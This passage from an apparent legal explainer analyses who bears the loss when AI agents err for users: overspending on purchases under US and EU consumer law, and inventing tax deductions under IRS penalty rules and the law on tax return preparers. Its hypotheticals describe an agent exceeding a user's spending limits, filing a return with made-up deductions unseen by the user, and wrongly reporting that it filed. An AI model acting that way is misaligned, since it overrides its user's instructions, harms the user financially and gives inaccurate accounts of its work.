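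Maya can at least limit future losses by telling her bank that the developer may no longer make payments. The CFPB's rule about exceeded authority stops applying to payments made after she does so.

### The banks' position and the debate in late 2026

The Consumer Bankers Association, the banks' trade body, is less sure that users must pay than some banks' warnings to customers suggest. Its *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) presents its conclusions from a two-day symposium held in autumn 2025 with banks, card networks, technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates. The paper warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes, which could be costly, but says it is "unclear, at best" whether the exception for people who hand over access applies to AI agents.

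In the association's view, the difficulty is that users of an agent authorise payments in advance, subject to conditions, and take no part when the payment happens. Banks must prove that a payment was authorised, but they may know little about what an outside company's agent did or why. The association expected that banks would have to reimburse customers in at least some of these disputes.

It also raised concerns about payments that bypass the card networks. Some AI and cryptocurrency companies are building cheaper ways to pay, for example with stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. An agent told to save money might choose one of these, and the user might discover only after a bad purchase that they had no right to dispute the charge. Regulation E may not apply to some of these payments.

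The association thought new legislation unlikely in the short term and possibly unnecessary. It suggested private rules that would bind developers, merchants and banks, much as the card networks' rules bind their members now. The association's members have an interest in this, since they, not developers, now pay for unauthorised transactions. The proposal is still sensible, because developers are the ones who can change how the agents behave.

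PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reports one of the warnings that banks gave customers in November 2026. Such a warning cannot increase a customer's liability, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not let consumers waive its protections. If a payment is unauthorised under Regulation E, the liability caps apply regardless of the account agreement. The notice shows how the bank intends to treat complaints, and the bank is probably right about the law for an ordinary overspend like Maya's.

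At a banking conference that month, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). On 2 December, members of the House of Representatives asked payment companies who should bear it. PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings* (2026) reports that FIS, which supplies technology to banks, told the members to look to existing payment rules. Those rules mostly leave the loss with the user when a purchase falls outside the user's instructions. Some large banks are trying to keep agents out of customers' accounts altogether, and lawyers interviewed for Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect that courts will have to test how far consumer protection law reaches.

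### Disputing the charge

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard offer more protection than the law requires. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, all the major networks have promised that cardholders will owe nothing for unauthorised transactions. The networks also allow chargebacks, which reverse a payment. The cardholder complains to the bank that issued the card, and that bank reclaims the money from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant. The merchant can contest the claim with evidence, and if the banks cannot agree, the network decides.

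Chargebacks mainly cover fraud, goods that never arrived or did not match their description, and refunds a merchant promised but did not pay. Maya's complaint fits none of these categories. The airline supplied exactly the ticket her agent ordered, and it has a record of her name, a valid card and acceptance of the fare conditions.

A card issuer's investigation is unlikely to help a consumer whose agent bought something by mistake. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau suggests that issuers check whether a disputed purchase fits the cardholder's usual spending and whether the goods went to her address. These checks are good at detecting theft, but they are less likely to catch an agent's mistake because an agent normally buys in its user's name and has the goods delivered to her home. An issuer may still choose to refund a good customer, since Regulation Z does not require it to hold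 her liable.

If a merchant fails to resolve a dispute, Regulation Z also lets a credit card user raise against the card issuer most of the claims and defences she has against the merchant, and withhold payment of the disputed amount. Debit card users lack this right. The cardholder must first have tried in good faith to settle the matter with the merchant. The purchase must normally have cost more than $50 and taken place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address, and state law determines where an online sale took place. The right covers only what she still owes on the purchase, so someone who has paid the bill in full cannot use it.

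This right gives Maya no better case than she has against the airline, and that case is weak. It would be more useful to the dog food buyer, who could refuse to pay the card issuer as well as the shop if a court agreed that the shop had reason to know of the mistake.

The Consumer Bankers Association doubts that the dispute system could handle widespread use of agents. Banks and merchants designed their procedures for purchases made by people. A single fault in a popular agent could produce the same wrong order for many users at once, such as 500 apples instead of 5. Merchants would bear much of the cost of the extra disputes, even when their own systems had worked properly.

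### Signed records of what the user wanted

Better evidence would make some of these disputes easier to resolve. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is a set of technical rules for producing such evidence. In Google's first published version, the central records are "mandates", digitally signed statements, so anyone can check who signed them and whether they have been altered. If the user is present, she signs a mandate for the final cart, with its contents and price. If she is not, she signs one in advance that describes what the agent may buy and within what limits. A separate mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

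Without such records, each company sees only its own part of the transaction. In Fortune's example of the unwanted shirt, the shop can show that the order came through the user's account, the developer can show that she said not to buy, and the payment company has a record of the charge. All three records are accurate, but none links the charge to the task the user set. She may have connected her shop account to the agent weeks earlier, and the shop cannot know that today's instruction was only to search.

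A signed mandate would close much of that gap, but it would not determine who pays. Suppose Maya had signed one for a refundable ticket costing no more than $200. The mandate would prove that her agent exceeded its authority, but under the CFPB's comments a consumer is liable in exactly that situation, so her bank could accept the mandate as evidence and still refuse a refund.

The mandate would help Maya more against the airline, if the airline received it before the sale and so had reason to know of the mistake. It would also be good evidence in a claim against the developer. But the Future of Privacy Forum points out that an agent's activity log could also help a company show that the user authorised the purchase. And if the developer's software turns "about $180" into a limit of $800 and Maya signs the mandate without reading it, the mandate will prove that she agreed to the $800 limit.

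The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents to keep real-time records of what they do when acting for users under documented and revocable authority. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to identify or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority. Fortune notes that the bill would not expressly require records linking the user's instruction to the shop's and the payment company's records.

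### American Express's protection for agent purchases

American Express has promised to pay for some agents' mistakes. Fortune (2026) reported the announcement on 14 April, and the company set out the main terms on its page *The next generation of commerce*, where it said it would offer the protection "in the future". By November, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported that American Express was the only card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI.

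The protection applies to US credit cards issued by American Express. The agent must be registered with the company, use its developer kit, and send it a statement of the cardholder's request that the cardholder has confirmed. If the purchase departs from that statement, American Express will cover the full price and other reasonable charges resulting directly from the error. The cardholder must first start a return with the merchant, if possible. The company can reject claims based on subjective wishes, such as a request for the "best" hotel or a "really nice" one, and it can change the terms at any time.

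Maya would have a good claim under these terms. Whether a ticket is refundable is easy to verify, and $640 is far more than $180. The word "about" would matter only if the agent had paid something like $210. But the claim requires that she used a registered agent, and in late 2026 there were very few. Apetrei (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*, describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet as the first product to use the American Express kit. Before each purchase, it shows the user the final cart and waits for confirmation, which prevents many of the errors the protection is meant to cover.

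Unlike the federal rules, the American Express scheme makes a purchase outside the user's instructions a reason for a refund. It also gives American Express a reason to be careful about which agents it registers, since it pays for their errors.

### The European right of withdrawal

European Union law has a simpler remedy for many online purchases. Under the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, a consumer who buys from a trader at a distance can generally withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason. For goods, the period runs from delivery, which helps users of agents because they may not learn of a purchase until the parcel arrives. The trader must refund the price and the standard delivery charge. The consumer normally pays to return the goods and may have to compensate the trader if she has used them more than was necessary to inspect them. Since June 2026, traders who sell online have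 also had to provide a withdrawal function on their websites. Britain kept a similar 14-day right after leaving the EU.

The consumer can return the goods without giving a reason, so nobody has to work out whether she or her software agent made the mistake, what the seller knew, or how much authority the agent had. The dog food buyer could send back all 101 unopened two-packs, although the postage would be high. American buyers have no general right to return online purchases without a reason, so they depend on the shop's returns policy unless the law of mistake helps.

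The exceptions to the right of withdrawal cover much of what people ask agents to buy. Consumers cannot withdraw from bookings for hotel rooms, hire cars or events on particular dates, because the trader might be unable to resell them. They also cannot return goods made to their specifications, food that spoils quickly or sealed hygiene products they have opened. They lose the right to withdraw from a download once it begins, if they agreed to let it begin and acknowledged that they would lose the right. The right does not cover passenger transport, so Maya could not use it to return her plane ticket if she were a consumer in Europe. The American 24-hour rule would help her more, if she noticed the mistake in time.

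## Why the taxpayer pays the penalty for an agent's false return

If Maya notices the invented deductions, she cannot cancel the tax return as she might cancel a plane ticket, but she can file an amended return and pay the missing $6,000 with interest. Under Treasury regulations, an honest taxpayer who does this before the IRS first contacts her about an audit avoids the penalty for inaccuracy. If the IRS finds the error first, she will owe a penalty on top of the tax unless she can show that she took proper care. Since 2000, courts have been working out what proper care means for people who use tax software, but those people did not have a program that read their documents and chose their deductions.

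### Signing the return

Taxpayers must sign their federal income tax returns. By signing Form 1040, the standard individual return, Maya declares under penalties of perjury that she has examined it and that it is true, correct and complete to the best of her knowledge and belief. According to RealClearMarkets' *Why Taxpayers Shouldn't Rely Exclusively On AI* (2026), the IRS holds the taxpayer accountable for every item even if a paid preparer also signs the return.

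A taxpayer who files with consumer software signs the return by choosing a five-digit PIN and confirming her identity with a figure from the previous year's return, usually her adjusted gross income. The tax code gives this signature the same force as one in ink, including for perjury. An agent with access to last year's return can supply both numbers, so it can sign and submit Maya's new return before she has seen any of it.

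If Maya enters the PIN herself, the return is hers even if she has not read it, because courts do not excuse taxpayers who sign unread returns. If she tells the agent to file for her and it enters the PIN, the law is less certain, and no court appears to have ruled on it. Treasury regulations let a human agent sign for a taxpayer only in limited cases, such as illness or a long absence from the country, and require a power of attorney. A program cannot hold a power of attorney, so a court that treated it like a human agent would have to find the signature invalid.

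A court is more likely to regard the program as a tool Maya used to sign. She asked it to file the return, and the tax code presumes that the person whose name is on a return signed it, so she would have to prove otherwise. Courts have even accepted joint returns that one spouse never signed, if that spouse intended to file jointly.

Disowning the return would seldom help Maya anyway. She would escape the penalty for inaccuracy, which applies only to someone who has filed a return, but she would face the penalty for late filing, which is 5% of the unpaid tax for each month or part of a month, up to 25%. If she had paid the $14,000 on time, this penalty could reach $1,500 on the remaining $6,000, more than she would owe for the inaccuracy. The IRS would also have no deadline for claiming the tax, instead of the usual three years from filing. Disowning a return makes sense mainly for a user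 who told her agent only to prepare it, discovers that the agent filed it, and promptly files a correct one.

### The penalty on $6,000

Section 6662 of the Internal Revenue Code imposes an accuracy-related penalty of 20% on tax underpaid through negligence or a "substantial understatement". For an individual, an understatement is substantial if it exceeds the greater of $5,000 and 10% of the correct tax. Maya's correct tax is $20,000, and 10% of that is $2,000, so her threshold is $5,000. Her understatement of $6,000 exceeds the threshold, so she owes a penalty of $1,200.

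She also owes interest on both the tax and the penalty, normally from the date the return was due. The IRS sets the rate each quarter. CPA Practice Advisor's *Tax Court Penalizes ‘Pretty Sophisticated’ Taxpayer* put the rate for underpaid estimated tax at 7% in September 2026, and the same rate applies to an underpayment like Maya's. If the IRS took two years to find the error and the rate stayed at 7%, she would owe about $1,080 in interest, bringing her bill to roughly $8,280.

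The size of the understatement is enough to justify the penalty, so the IRS does not have to prove that Maya was careless. In the Tax Court it must show that the understatement is large enough and, in most cases, that a supervisor approved the penalty in writing. Maya then has to prove a defence. If the agent's inventions had saved her only $4,000, the IRS would have had to show negligence. Under the regulations, a taxpayer is probably negligent if she makes no reasonable attempt to check a deduction that a sensible person would think too good to be true. A separate penalty of 75% applies to fraud, which depends on what somebody knew or intended.

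Some taxpayers avoid the 20% penalty because their reading of the law was wrong but defensible. FBT Gibbons' *Avoiding IRS Accuracy Penalties for a Substantial Underpayment of Tax* explains that a taxpayer can show either substantial authority for the position, or a reasonable basis for it and adequate disclosure. A user might have one of these defences if her agent took a debatable view of a real expense, but not if the expense never existed.

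### Reasonable cause and advice from a professional

Maya's main hope is section 6664(c), which removes the penalty from any part of an underpayment for which she had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. Under the regulations, the most important factor is usually how much effort she made to work out the right tax, but her experience, knowledge and education also count. Gray Reed's *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (2025) notes that the regulations treat reasonable cause as compatible with an honest misunderstanding of fact or law and with an isolated error in calculating or copying.

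Many taxpayers argue that they relied on an adviser. The leading case is *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner* (2000), in which doctors had claimed deductions for a life insurance arrangement on the advice of the people selling it. The Tax Court held that a taxpayer who relies on advice must show that the adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise to justify the reliance, that the taxpayer gave the adviser the necessary and accurate information, and that the taxpayer actually relied on the adviser's judgment in good faith. The doctors failed this test, partly because the salesmen were not tax experts and profited if the doctors believed them.

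A taxpayer who hires a human professional can still owe the penalty. In *Ataya v. Commissioner* (2025), described in Current Federal Tax Developments' *Tax Court Sustains Accuracy-Related Penalties*, the court applied the same three conditions and upheld the penalties.

### Deadlines and electronic filing

Reliance on someone else is a much weaker excuse for missing a deadline. In *United States v. Boyle* (1985), an executor had hired a lawyer to file an estate tax return, but the lawyer's office left the due date off its calendar and the return was three months late. The Supreme Court held that the executor had no reasonable cause, because he could not delegate the duty to file on time. A layperson usually cannot judge whether an expert's advice on tax law is correct, but can know without an expert's help that returns have deadlines.

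Some taxpayers argued that the rule made less sense for electronic returns, which a professional or a program transmits for them. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in *Lee v. United States* (2023), holding a doctor responsible after his accountant failed to file his returns for three years. In *Spottiswood v. United States* (2018), a California court ruled against a couple who submitted their return through TurboTax and didn't notice that the IRS had rejected it. Maya would be in the same position if her agent wrongly reported that it had filed her return. She can protect herself by checking that the IRS has accepted it.

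*Boyle* also separates legal advice from routine tasks that call for no judgment. Bloomberg Government's *Don’t Trust AI, Always Verify. Tax Law Still Needs Humans* applies this distinction to lawyers and argues that checking whether a cited case exists is a routine task, so someone who leaves it to an AI model without confirming the result has not relied on legal judgment. The same argument could apply to parts of an agent's work on a tax return. Maya's agent does something an adviser might do when it decides whether an expense is deductible, but she could check in seconds whether it copied her wages correctly from her employer's statement.

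### Taxpayers who blamed their software

Courts usually answer taxpayers who blame software with reasoning from *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000). In that case, the Tax Court upheld a penalty against a man who attributed some of his errors to a tax program, remarking that such software is only as good as the information people put into it.

That remark fitted the facts of *Bulakites v. Commissioner* (2017), described in The Tax Adviser, an accountants' journal. Barry Bulakites, an insurance consultant, used TurboTax, which fills in the return from the user's answers to a series of questions. He deducted interest of $31,000 for one year and $48,000 for the next on a loan he could produce no paperwork for. He also deducted extra payments to his former wife, based only on an oral agreement, and a business loss of $185,673, of which the IRS allowed $142. He said that the program had lured him into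 some of these claims. The court upheld the penalties because he had supplied the answers that produced the unsupported deductions.

The software defence had become famous in 2009, when Timothy Geithner, the nominee for Treasury Secretary, implied that TurboTax was partly to blame for his unpaid taxes. The IRS had waived his penalties. Marr (2013), in *You're Only as Good as Your Tax Software*, recounts how other taxpayers then tried the same argument and lost. One, who had combined losses from her property business with unrelated ones, cited a Wikipedia article about Geithner. Another, Parker, worked for the International Monetary Fund, as Geithner had, and also failed to pay self-employment tax. He said TurboTax had wrongly told him that the tax due included his social security contributions. The court upheld his penalty, partly because he should have seen the problem when he reviewed the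 return.

Kurt Olsen, a patent attorney at the Department of Energy, won his case in the Tax Court in 2011. His wife had received interest from a trust, which came with a tax form the couple had never seen before, so Olsen bought a more advanced version of his software to deal with it. He entered the trust's name and tax number correctly but made a mistake elsewhere that kept the interest off the return, and the program's checks did not reveal it. The couple understated their tax by $9,297, and the IRS imposed a penalty of $1,859. The court cancelled the penalty because Olsen had made a single copying error despite a real effort to get an unfamiliar item right. It added that his security clearance gave him a strong reason to report his income properly.

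Marr thinks the court was wrong because Olsen made the error himself, did not consult a professional, and failed to notice that the income was missing from the finished return. The case does reveal little about faulty software. The judge excused Olsen for his diligence, and the software mattered mainly because he had paid for a better version and used its checks. The opinion has no value as precedent, although other judges have cited it.

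In *Candice L. Busch et al. v. Commissioner* (2022), the U.S. Tax Court heard that Mrs Busch had typed $21,201.25 as the mortgage interest she and her husband had paid. The couple said the program accepted only whole dollars and turned the figure into $2,120,125. The error reduced their taxable income to zero, and the IRS refunded all the tax their employers had withheld. The judge accepted that people make honest mistakes with software. But he held that "the mistaken entry is not the real problem", because the couple had a duty to review the return before filing it and even a quick glance would probably have caught the mistake. This decision is not a precedent either.

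The reasoning in *Busch* matters more to Maya than the remark in *Bunney*. She gave her agent accurate documents, so she can say that the false information came from the program, but the failure to read the return was her own. If she is single and has ordinary income, the agent must have taken about $26,000 off her taxable income to save her $6,000 in tax. A taxpayer who looked at the list of deductions would probably notice that she had never spent the money.

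A taxpayer's case for blaming software is weakest when the error is clerical and easy to see. According to the tax blog Procedurally Taxing's commentary on the Busches' case, the argument would probably work better when the software gets the tax treatment of an item wrong. The same commentary notes that taxpayers can generally rely on a human accountant to whom they gave all the necessary information, but must still catch obvious mistakes such as errors in addition.

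### Proving that the software failed

The Tax Court considered an alleged software malfunction in *Dealers Auto Auction of Southwest LLC v. Commissioner* (2025). The company had to report cash payments of more than $10,000 and used a program to help prepare the forms. It filed 116 forms for 2016 but should have filed at least 266 more, and the IRS imposed a penalty of $118,140. As Gray Reed explains, the court rejected the government's claim that a software malfunction can never be reasonable cause.

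The company still lost because, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *LLC lacks reasonable cause for information-reporting failures*, it could not show what had gone wrong with the program or that its staff had entered the payments correctly. It also had no adequate controls of its own, and the low number of forms should have made it suspicious, since the records for 2014 showed 212. The case concerned a different penalty with its own regulations, but users of AI agents would struggle to meet the court's demand for proof. An agent may give a different answer when someone repeats the task, and the developer holds most of the records that could show why it invented a deduction. Maya would need to have saved her documents and instructions, and preferably the agent's own account of what it did.

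### When the software states the law wrongly

Jiaxing Huang's case is closer to the problem of an AI agent, because she says that the program gave her the wrong rule. In 2015 and 2016 her parents, who lived abroad, gave her money to settle in the United States and buy a house. TurboTax's guidance was that a person who receives a gift of money has nothing to report, however large the amount. That is right for most gifts within the United States, but someone who receives large gifts from abroad must report them on Form 3520, even though no tax is due. The penalty for not reporting a gift is 5% of its value for each month of delay, up to 25%.

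Huang learned of the rule in April 2018 and promptly filed the forms. The IRS automatically imposed penalties of $62,496.25 and $28,742.50. It then mistakenly counted one penalty twice, which raised the total to more than $153,000, and later reduced the total to $36,495.50. Huang paid that sum with interest and sued for a refund. She argued that the rule was obscure, that she was not a tax expert, and that relying on TurboTax was like relying on a professional.

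The government asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to dismiss *Huang v. United States of America* (2025). It argued that Huang had consulted no professional and had not shown that she gave TurboTax full and accurate information about each gift. It also pointed out that the same court had rejected a TurboTax defence in *Spottiswood*. The judge let her reasonable-cause claim continue. He noted that the court in *Spottiswood* had ruled at a later stage, when it had evidence, whereas Huang needed only a plausible claim. He counted in her favour the program's wrong statement, the complexity of the rules, her inexperience and her quick correction, and he cited Olsen's victory in the Tax Court.

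The ruling shows only that a taxpayer who followed TurboTax's instructions has an argument worth considering. The judge did not hold that TurboTax was a competent professional adviser, and according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS's Penalty Policy for Foreign Gifts Discourages Compliance*, it is still undecided when, if ever, information from TurboTax counts as advice.

Jinming Zhang has a similar case before another judge of the same court. She received $287,108 in wedding gifts from her family in China in 2017, used TurboTax, and did not file Form 3520 until October 2018. The IRS imposed a penalty of $71,777 and later reduced it to $57,422. In *Zhang v. Internal Revenue Service* (2026), the judge dismissed several of her claims but did not rule on whether she had reasonable cause, because the IRS conceded that this claim should go forward.

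Zhang's claim looks weaker than Huang's. In the court's account of the facts, TurboTax did not tell her to leave the gifts unreported. She also has a graduate education in accounting, had worked as an internal auditor for the Chinese government, and came to the United States in 2014 to take the certified public accountant exam. Because a taxpayer's education and experience count in the test, the government may argue that she should have known to check. As of early December 2026, no court appeared to have decided in either case whether relying on the software was reasonable.

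### A successful defence with human advisers

The owners of a poultry business claimed research tax credits on the recommendation of alliantgroup, a consulting firm. In *George v. Commissioner* (2026), the Tax Court rejected some of their tax position but accepted that they had reasonably relied on the firm's advice. Federal Tax Procedure's *Tax Court Finds Reasonable Cause to Rely Upon alliantgroup Research Credit Advice* (2026) quotes the court's reasons at length.

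The firm had more than 12 years of experience in such work and employed tax lawyers, including one who specialised in agricultural research credits. The company's long-standing accountants had recommended it. Over three years, the firm examined the company's records, interviewed employees from senior executives to field technicians, and gave the owners detailed reports. The court found that the firm was competent, that it had the information it needed, and that the owners had relied on its analysis in good faith.

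Maya's agent might meet some of these conditions. It may have read every document she has and know more tax law than most human preparers. But no accountant recommended it after years of working with her, and nobody gave her a report on the deductions. The missing report hurts her case most, because the owners in *George* read an analysis and decided to follow it, whereas Maya did not know her agent had claimed the deductions. She trusted the program in general, but she can hardly say she relied on its judgment about a deduction she had never heard of.

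### Which rule fits an AI agent

No American or British court appears to have decided whether reliance on a chatbot or an AI agent can excuse an error in a tax return. The reported tax cases about AI mostly concern court papers. *A recipe for sanctions*, in the Journal of Accountancy, discusses *Clinco v. Commissioner*, which involved legal authorities that an AI model had made up. *AI at the tax tribunal* (Cattell, 2026) describes three British cases in which AI was also used in the proceedings. In one, a woman appealing against a penalty cited fictitious decisions to the tribunal.

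The IRS's advice to the public would count against Maya. In *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?*, the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, warns that people should not rely solely on AI-generated tax advice and remain responsible for their returns. It cites a Washington Post test in which two tax companies' chatbots gave inaccurate or irrelevant first answers to as many as half of 16 complex questions. Both companies told users to verify the answers. Wood LLP, a tax law firm, thinks the IRS is unlikely to accept reliance on AI advice that no tax professional has checked.

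These warnings do not bind a court, and the Post tested much older chatbots. As agents improve, it will be harder to argue that a layperson is unreasonable to trust one, particularly if it makes fewer mistakes than the preparer she could afford. If a developer advertises expert-level accuracy but tells users in its terms to check everything, the user could also argue that she relied on the agent in good faith.

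The regulations pose a separate difficulty because they define advice as a communication of the analysis or conclusion of "a person, other than the taxpayer". People at Intuit presumably wrote or approved the sentence on which Huang relied, and TurboTax showed it to other users, so a court could treat it as the company's conclusion. A language model, however, composes its answer for one user, and nobody at the developer sees it first. Maya would have to argue that the developer, which is legally a person, gives advice through its product. If a court disagreed, she could still use the general test of reasonable cause, as Olsen did, since that test does not require an adviser.

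On the current facts, Maya should expect to pay the $1,200. If she did not open the return, she is in the same position as the Busches. If she opened it and saw $26,000 of deductions she did not recognise, she should have asked about them.

She would have a better case if she had asked and the agent had misled her about the law. Suppose she is an employee who works from home, and the return includes a deduction for her home office. She asks whether she is entitled to it, and the agent says she is and gives a convincing explanation. Employees cannot claim this deduction on a federal return, but many people do not know that. Her expenses were real, she reviewed the return, and she relied on a specific answer, so she could draw on both Huang's argument and Olsen's diligence. An error buried in an unfamiliar form might also be excusable if she had seriously tried to check it.

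An agent's design can therefore affect its user's defence. If the agent lists every deduction beside its supporting document, Maya can review the return in a few minutes and may catch the invented ones. If she ignores such a list, a court will find it harder to excuse her.

Scholars saw the need for clearer rules before AI agents existed. Mock and Shurtz, in *The TurboTax Defense*, criticised the courts for not explaining when reliance on software is justified and asked the Treasury to issue detailed guidance. In March 2026 the Bloomberg Government opinion article *IRS Standards on AI and Tax Preparation Would Protect Businesses* was still asking for comprehensive federal guidance on AI in tax preparation, and complained that software companies promote AI tools while passing liability for errors to their clients. Gray Reed also raises the open question of whether a taxpayer can rely on an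 accountant who relied on AI. That taxpayer would at least have a human professional whose competence a court could assess.

### The British rule on careless errors

In Britain, a penalty depends first on how careful the taxpayer was, whereas under section 6662 it can depend first on the size of the error. Under Schedule 24 to the Finance Act 2007, the tax authority, HMRC, can penalise a taxpayer for her own inaccuracy only if it was deliberate or careless, meaning that she failed to take reasonable care. *Suspension of penalties for a one-off tax error*, from the English accountants' institute, ICAEW, puts the penalty for a careless error at 0% to 30% of the tax at stake, depending partly on whether the taxpayer disclosed the error before HMRC prompted her. If Maya were British and had carelessly underpaid £6,000, her penalty could be anything from nothing to £1,800.

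Schedule 24 also covers documents that someone else submits on a taxpayer's behalf. The taxpayer is liable for a careless inaccuracy in such a document, but not for what her agent did or failed to do if she satisfies HMRC that she took reasonable care. In *Hanson v HMRC* (2012), a tribunal cancelled a penalty because the taxpayer had given his long-standing accountants the facts and reasonably trusted them on a technical question. The Schedule was not written with AI agents in mind, and a tribunal might well regard the program as Maya's tool and the return as her own document. It would still have to decide whether she had been careless.

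Tribunals judge carelessness by what a responsible person with the taxpayer's experience and other relevant attributes would have done in the same situation. Tax Journal's *Krason careless conduct* reports a 2026 case in which HMRC first accused a man of underpaying deliberately and then argued that he had at least been careless. The First-tier Tribunal rejected all HMRC's reasons. The test could protect a taxpayer who made a sensible attempt to check an agent's work and missed something technical, but probably not one who let a program file a return she hadn't read.

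HMRC can also suspend the penalty for a careless error for up to two years if this would encourage the taxpayer to avoid such penalties in future. How well suspension works for one-off errors is disputed, and the Upper Tribunal considered this in *Cox v HMRC* (2026). For someone who plans to keep using an agent, a suitable condition would be to check each deduction against a receipt or statement before the agent files the next return.

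## When the developer counts as a tax return preparer

Maya owes her $1,200 penalty as the taxpayer, but the developer can owe a separate penalty for the same invented deductions if it is a "tax return preparer". A preparer must also keep records and protect her information. Congress wrote these rules with accountants and other paid preparers in mind. In 1985 the IRS ruled that a company selling tax software could be a preparer too, though the agency appears to have rarely used that ruling since.

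### The definition of a preparer

Section 7701(a)(36) of the Internal Revenue Code defines a tax return preparer as any person who prepares, for compensation, all or a substantial portion of a tax return or refund claim, or who employs others to do so. A company counts as a person. Someone who merely provides typing, copying or "other mechanical assistance" is not a preparer.

The IRS regulation detailing this definition, *§ 301.7701–15*, also covers people who don't fill in the form themselves. Anyone who advises on whether an entry belongs on a return, how to classify it or how large it should be counts as having prepared that entry. So does anyone whose information and advice make completing the return "largely a mechanical or clerical matter". Developers can count as preparers even if they have no qualifications or are based outside the United States.

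One of the regulation's examples of mechanical assistance is a firm that handles employment tax returns. The firm is not a preparer if it only processes a client's figures and files the return, but it is one if it also advises the client on whether the client's workers are employees or independent contractors, because it has then exercised judgment about tax law.

### The 1985 rulings on software

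In *Rev. Rul. 85-189* (1985), the IRS considered a company, X, that sold a program for completing Form 1040. The program explained what counted as income and what the customer could deduct, and he then typed in his figures. From these, it worked out which deductions and credits he qualified for. Nobody at X helped him or saw the return.

X had failed to update the program for a change in the law. From 1983, a taxpayer who claimed a tax credit for buying business property had to subtract half the credit from the property's cost before calculating depreciation. The program still used the full cost, so the customer deducted too much and underpaid his tax.

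The IRS held that X was the preparer of the customer's return, even though X's staff had neither entered the figures nor reviewed the result. The test was whether X had "given substantive tax instructions in the computer program", and X met it because the program applied a rule of tax law to the customer's facts. X could therefore owe a penalty if its negligent or intentional disregard of the rules caused an error in the return.

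*Rev. Rul. 85-187* (1985) dealt with the same mistake in a service for professionals. Accountants and lawyers filled in worksheets about their clients, and a firm's computer turned the worksheets into finished returns for them to sign. The firm never dealt with the public, and the professionals had already decided how to classify the income and which items were deductible. But a return can have more than one preparer, and the IRS held that the firm was one because its program determined how much depreciation to allow.

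Later changes do not seem to have overturned these rulings. Congress extended the definition from income tax to other federal taxes in 2007, and the Treasury rewrote the regulation the next year but kept the mechanical-completion test that the IRS had relied on in 1985. In an older edition of its penalty manual, written between those two changes, the IRS told staff that companies selling tax programs to taxpayers might be preparers. The current edition, *Preparer and Promoter Penalties* (2024), simply refers staff to the regulation and "various revenue rulings" for the definition.

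Swider's *CPAs vs. AI Tax Advisors*, however, states that commercial tax software falls under the exception for mechanical assistance. That is hard to reconcile with the 1985 rulings, since a program that decides whether someone qualifies for a deduction does much more than type. But a revenue ruling is only the IRS's reading of the law, and a court could disagree.

The closest court decision is a bankruptcy case, *In re Reynoso* (2007). A federal appeals court held that the seller of an online program that completed bankruptcy forms from customers' answers was a "bankruptcy petition preparer". The bankruptcy code defines this term similarly to "tax return preparer", as a person who is paid to prepare documents for filing.

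### A calculator, a chatbot and an agent

A program gives mechanical assistance if it only adds up figures the user has classified and looks up the tax on the total. *Tax Administration* (2009), a report on tax software by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes free online forms with only a basic calculator. The supplier of such forms would not be a preparer. TurboTax and similar programs, by contrast, apply tax law to the user's answers, much as X's program did.

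A chatbot's developer is harder to classify. Suppose Maya fills in her own return and asks a chatbot whether she can deduct $5,000 of medical expenses. If it says yes and she enters the figure, the regulation's wording suggests that the developer prepared that entry. But the developer becomes a preparer only if the entry is a substantial portion of the return and the developer knew or should have known it was.

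The regulation also exempts advisers who do not sign the return if the entries they advised on total less than $10,000, or less than $400,000 and less than 20% of the taxpayer's adjusted gross income. For a user with an adjusted gross income of $130,000, the exemption would cover deductions totaling less than $26,000. Advice about transactions that have not yet happened generally does not make someone a preparer either. Most chatbots therefore fall outside the definition, although one that guides a user through every line of a return might not.

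Maya's agent read her documents, chose the deductions, completed the form and filed it. If X was a preparer, the developer of this agent should be one too. The exemption for small entries does not apply, because the agent prepared the whole return.

Unlike X, the developer could argue that it gave no "substantive tax instructions". X's programmers had written a depreciation rule into their code, but nobody at the developer wrote a rule that produced Maya's deductions. The IRS could reply that its reasoning also relied on the substantive determinations X's program made about the customer's return, and an agent makes many more of these. It would also be odd to excuse a developer because it had less control over its product than X had.

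The return can still be Maya's own even if the developer is its preparer, just as a person who hires an accountant to prepare her return files it as her own. The case is weaker against the developer of a general web-browsing agent that a user sends to a tax site, because both rulings concerned programs that companies had built and sold for tax work.

### When the agent comes with a subscription

Maya paid $40 for her return, so her developer prepared it for compensation. Many users will instead pay a monthly fee for an agent that also books restaurants and answers email. The regulation excludes a person who prepares a return with "no explicit or implicit agreement for compensation", and the IRS does not appear to have explained how this exclusion applies to a general subscription.

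A subscriber agrees to pay the developer for whatever the agent does. If the developer advertises that the agent can prepare tax returns, part of the fee can reasonably be considered payment for that work. The developer would have a better argument that it isn't paid to prepare returns if its terms prohibited tax work and the agent normally refused it.

A developer that gives its agent away and earns nothing from the returns is probably not a preparer, however many returns the agent completes. But the definition does not require the payment to come from the taxpayer, so a developer that earns a commission from a lender whenever its agent arranges a loan against a tax refund would find it harder to argue that it was unpaid.

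### Whether the model maker could be a preparer

The regulation covers people who advise another preparer as well as those who advise the taxpayer. Suppose the developer sends Maya's documents to the model maker's servers, receives a list of deductions and puts them on the form. The model maker is then in much the same position as the firm in Revenue Ruling 85-187, which never met the taxpayers but used a computer to make decisions about their returns.

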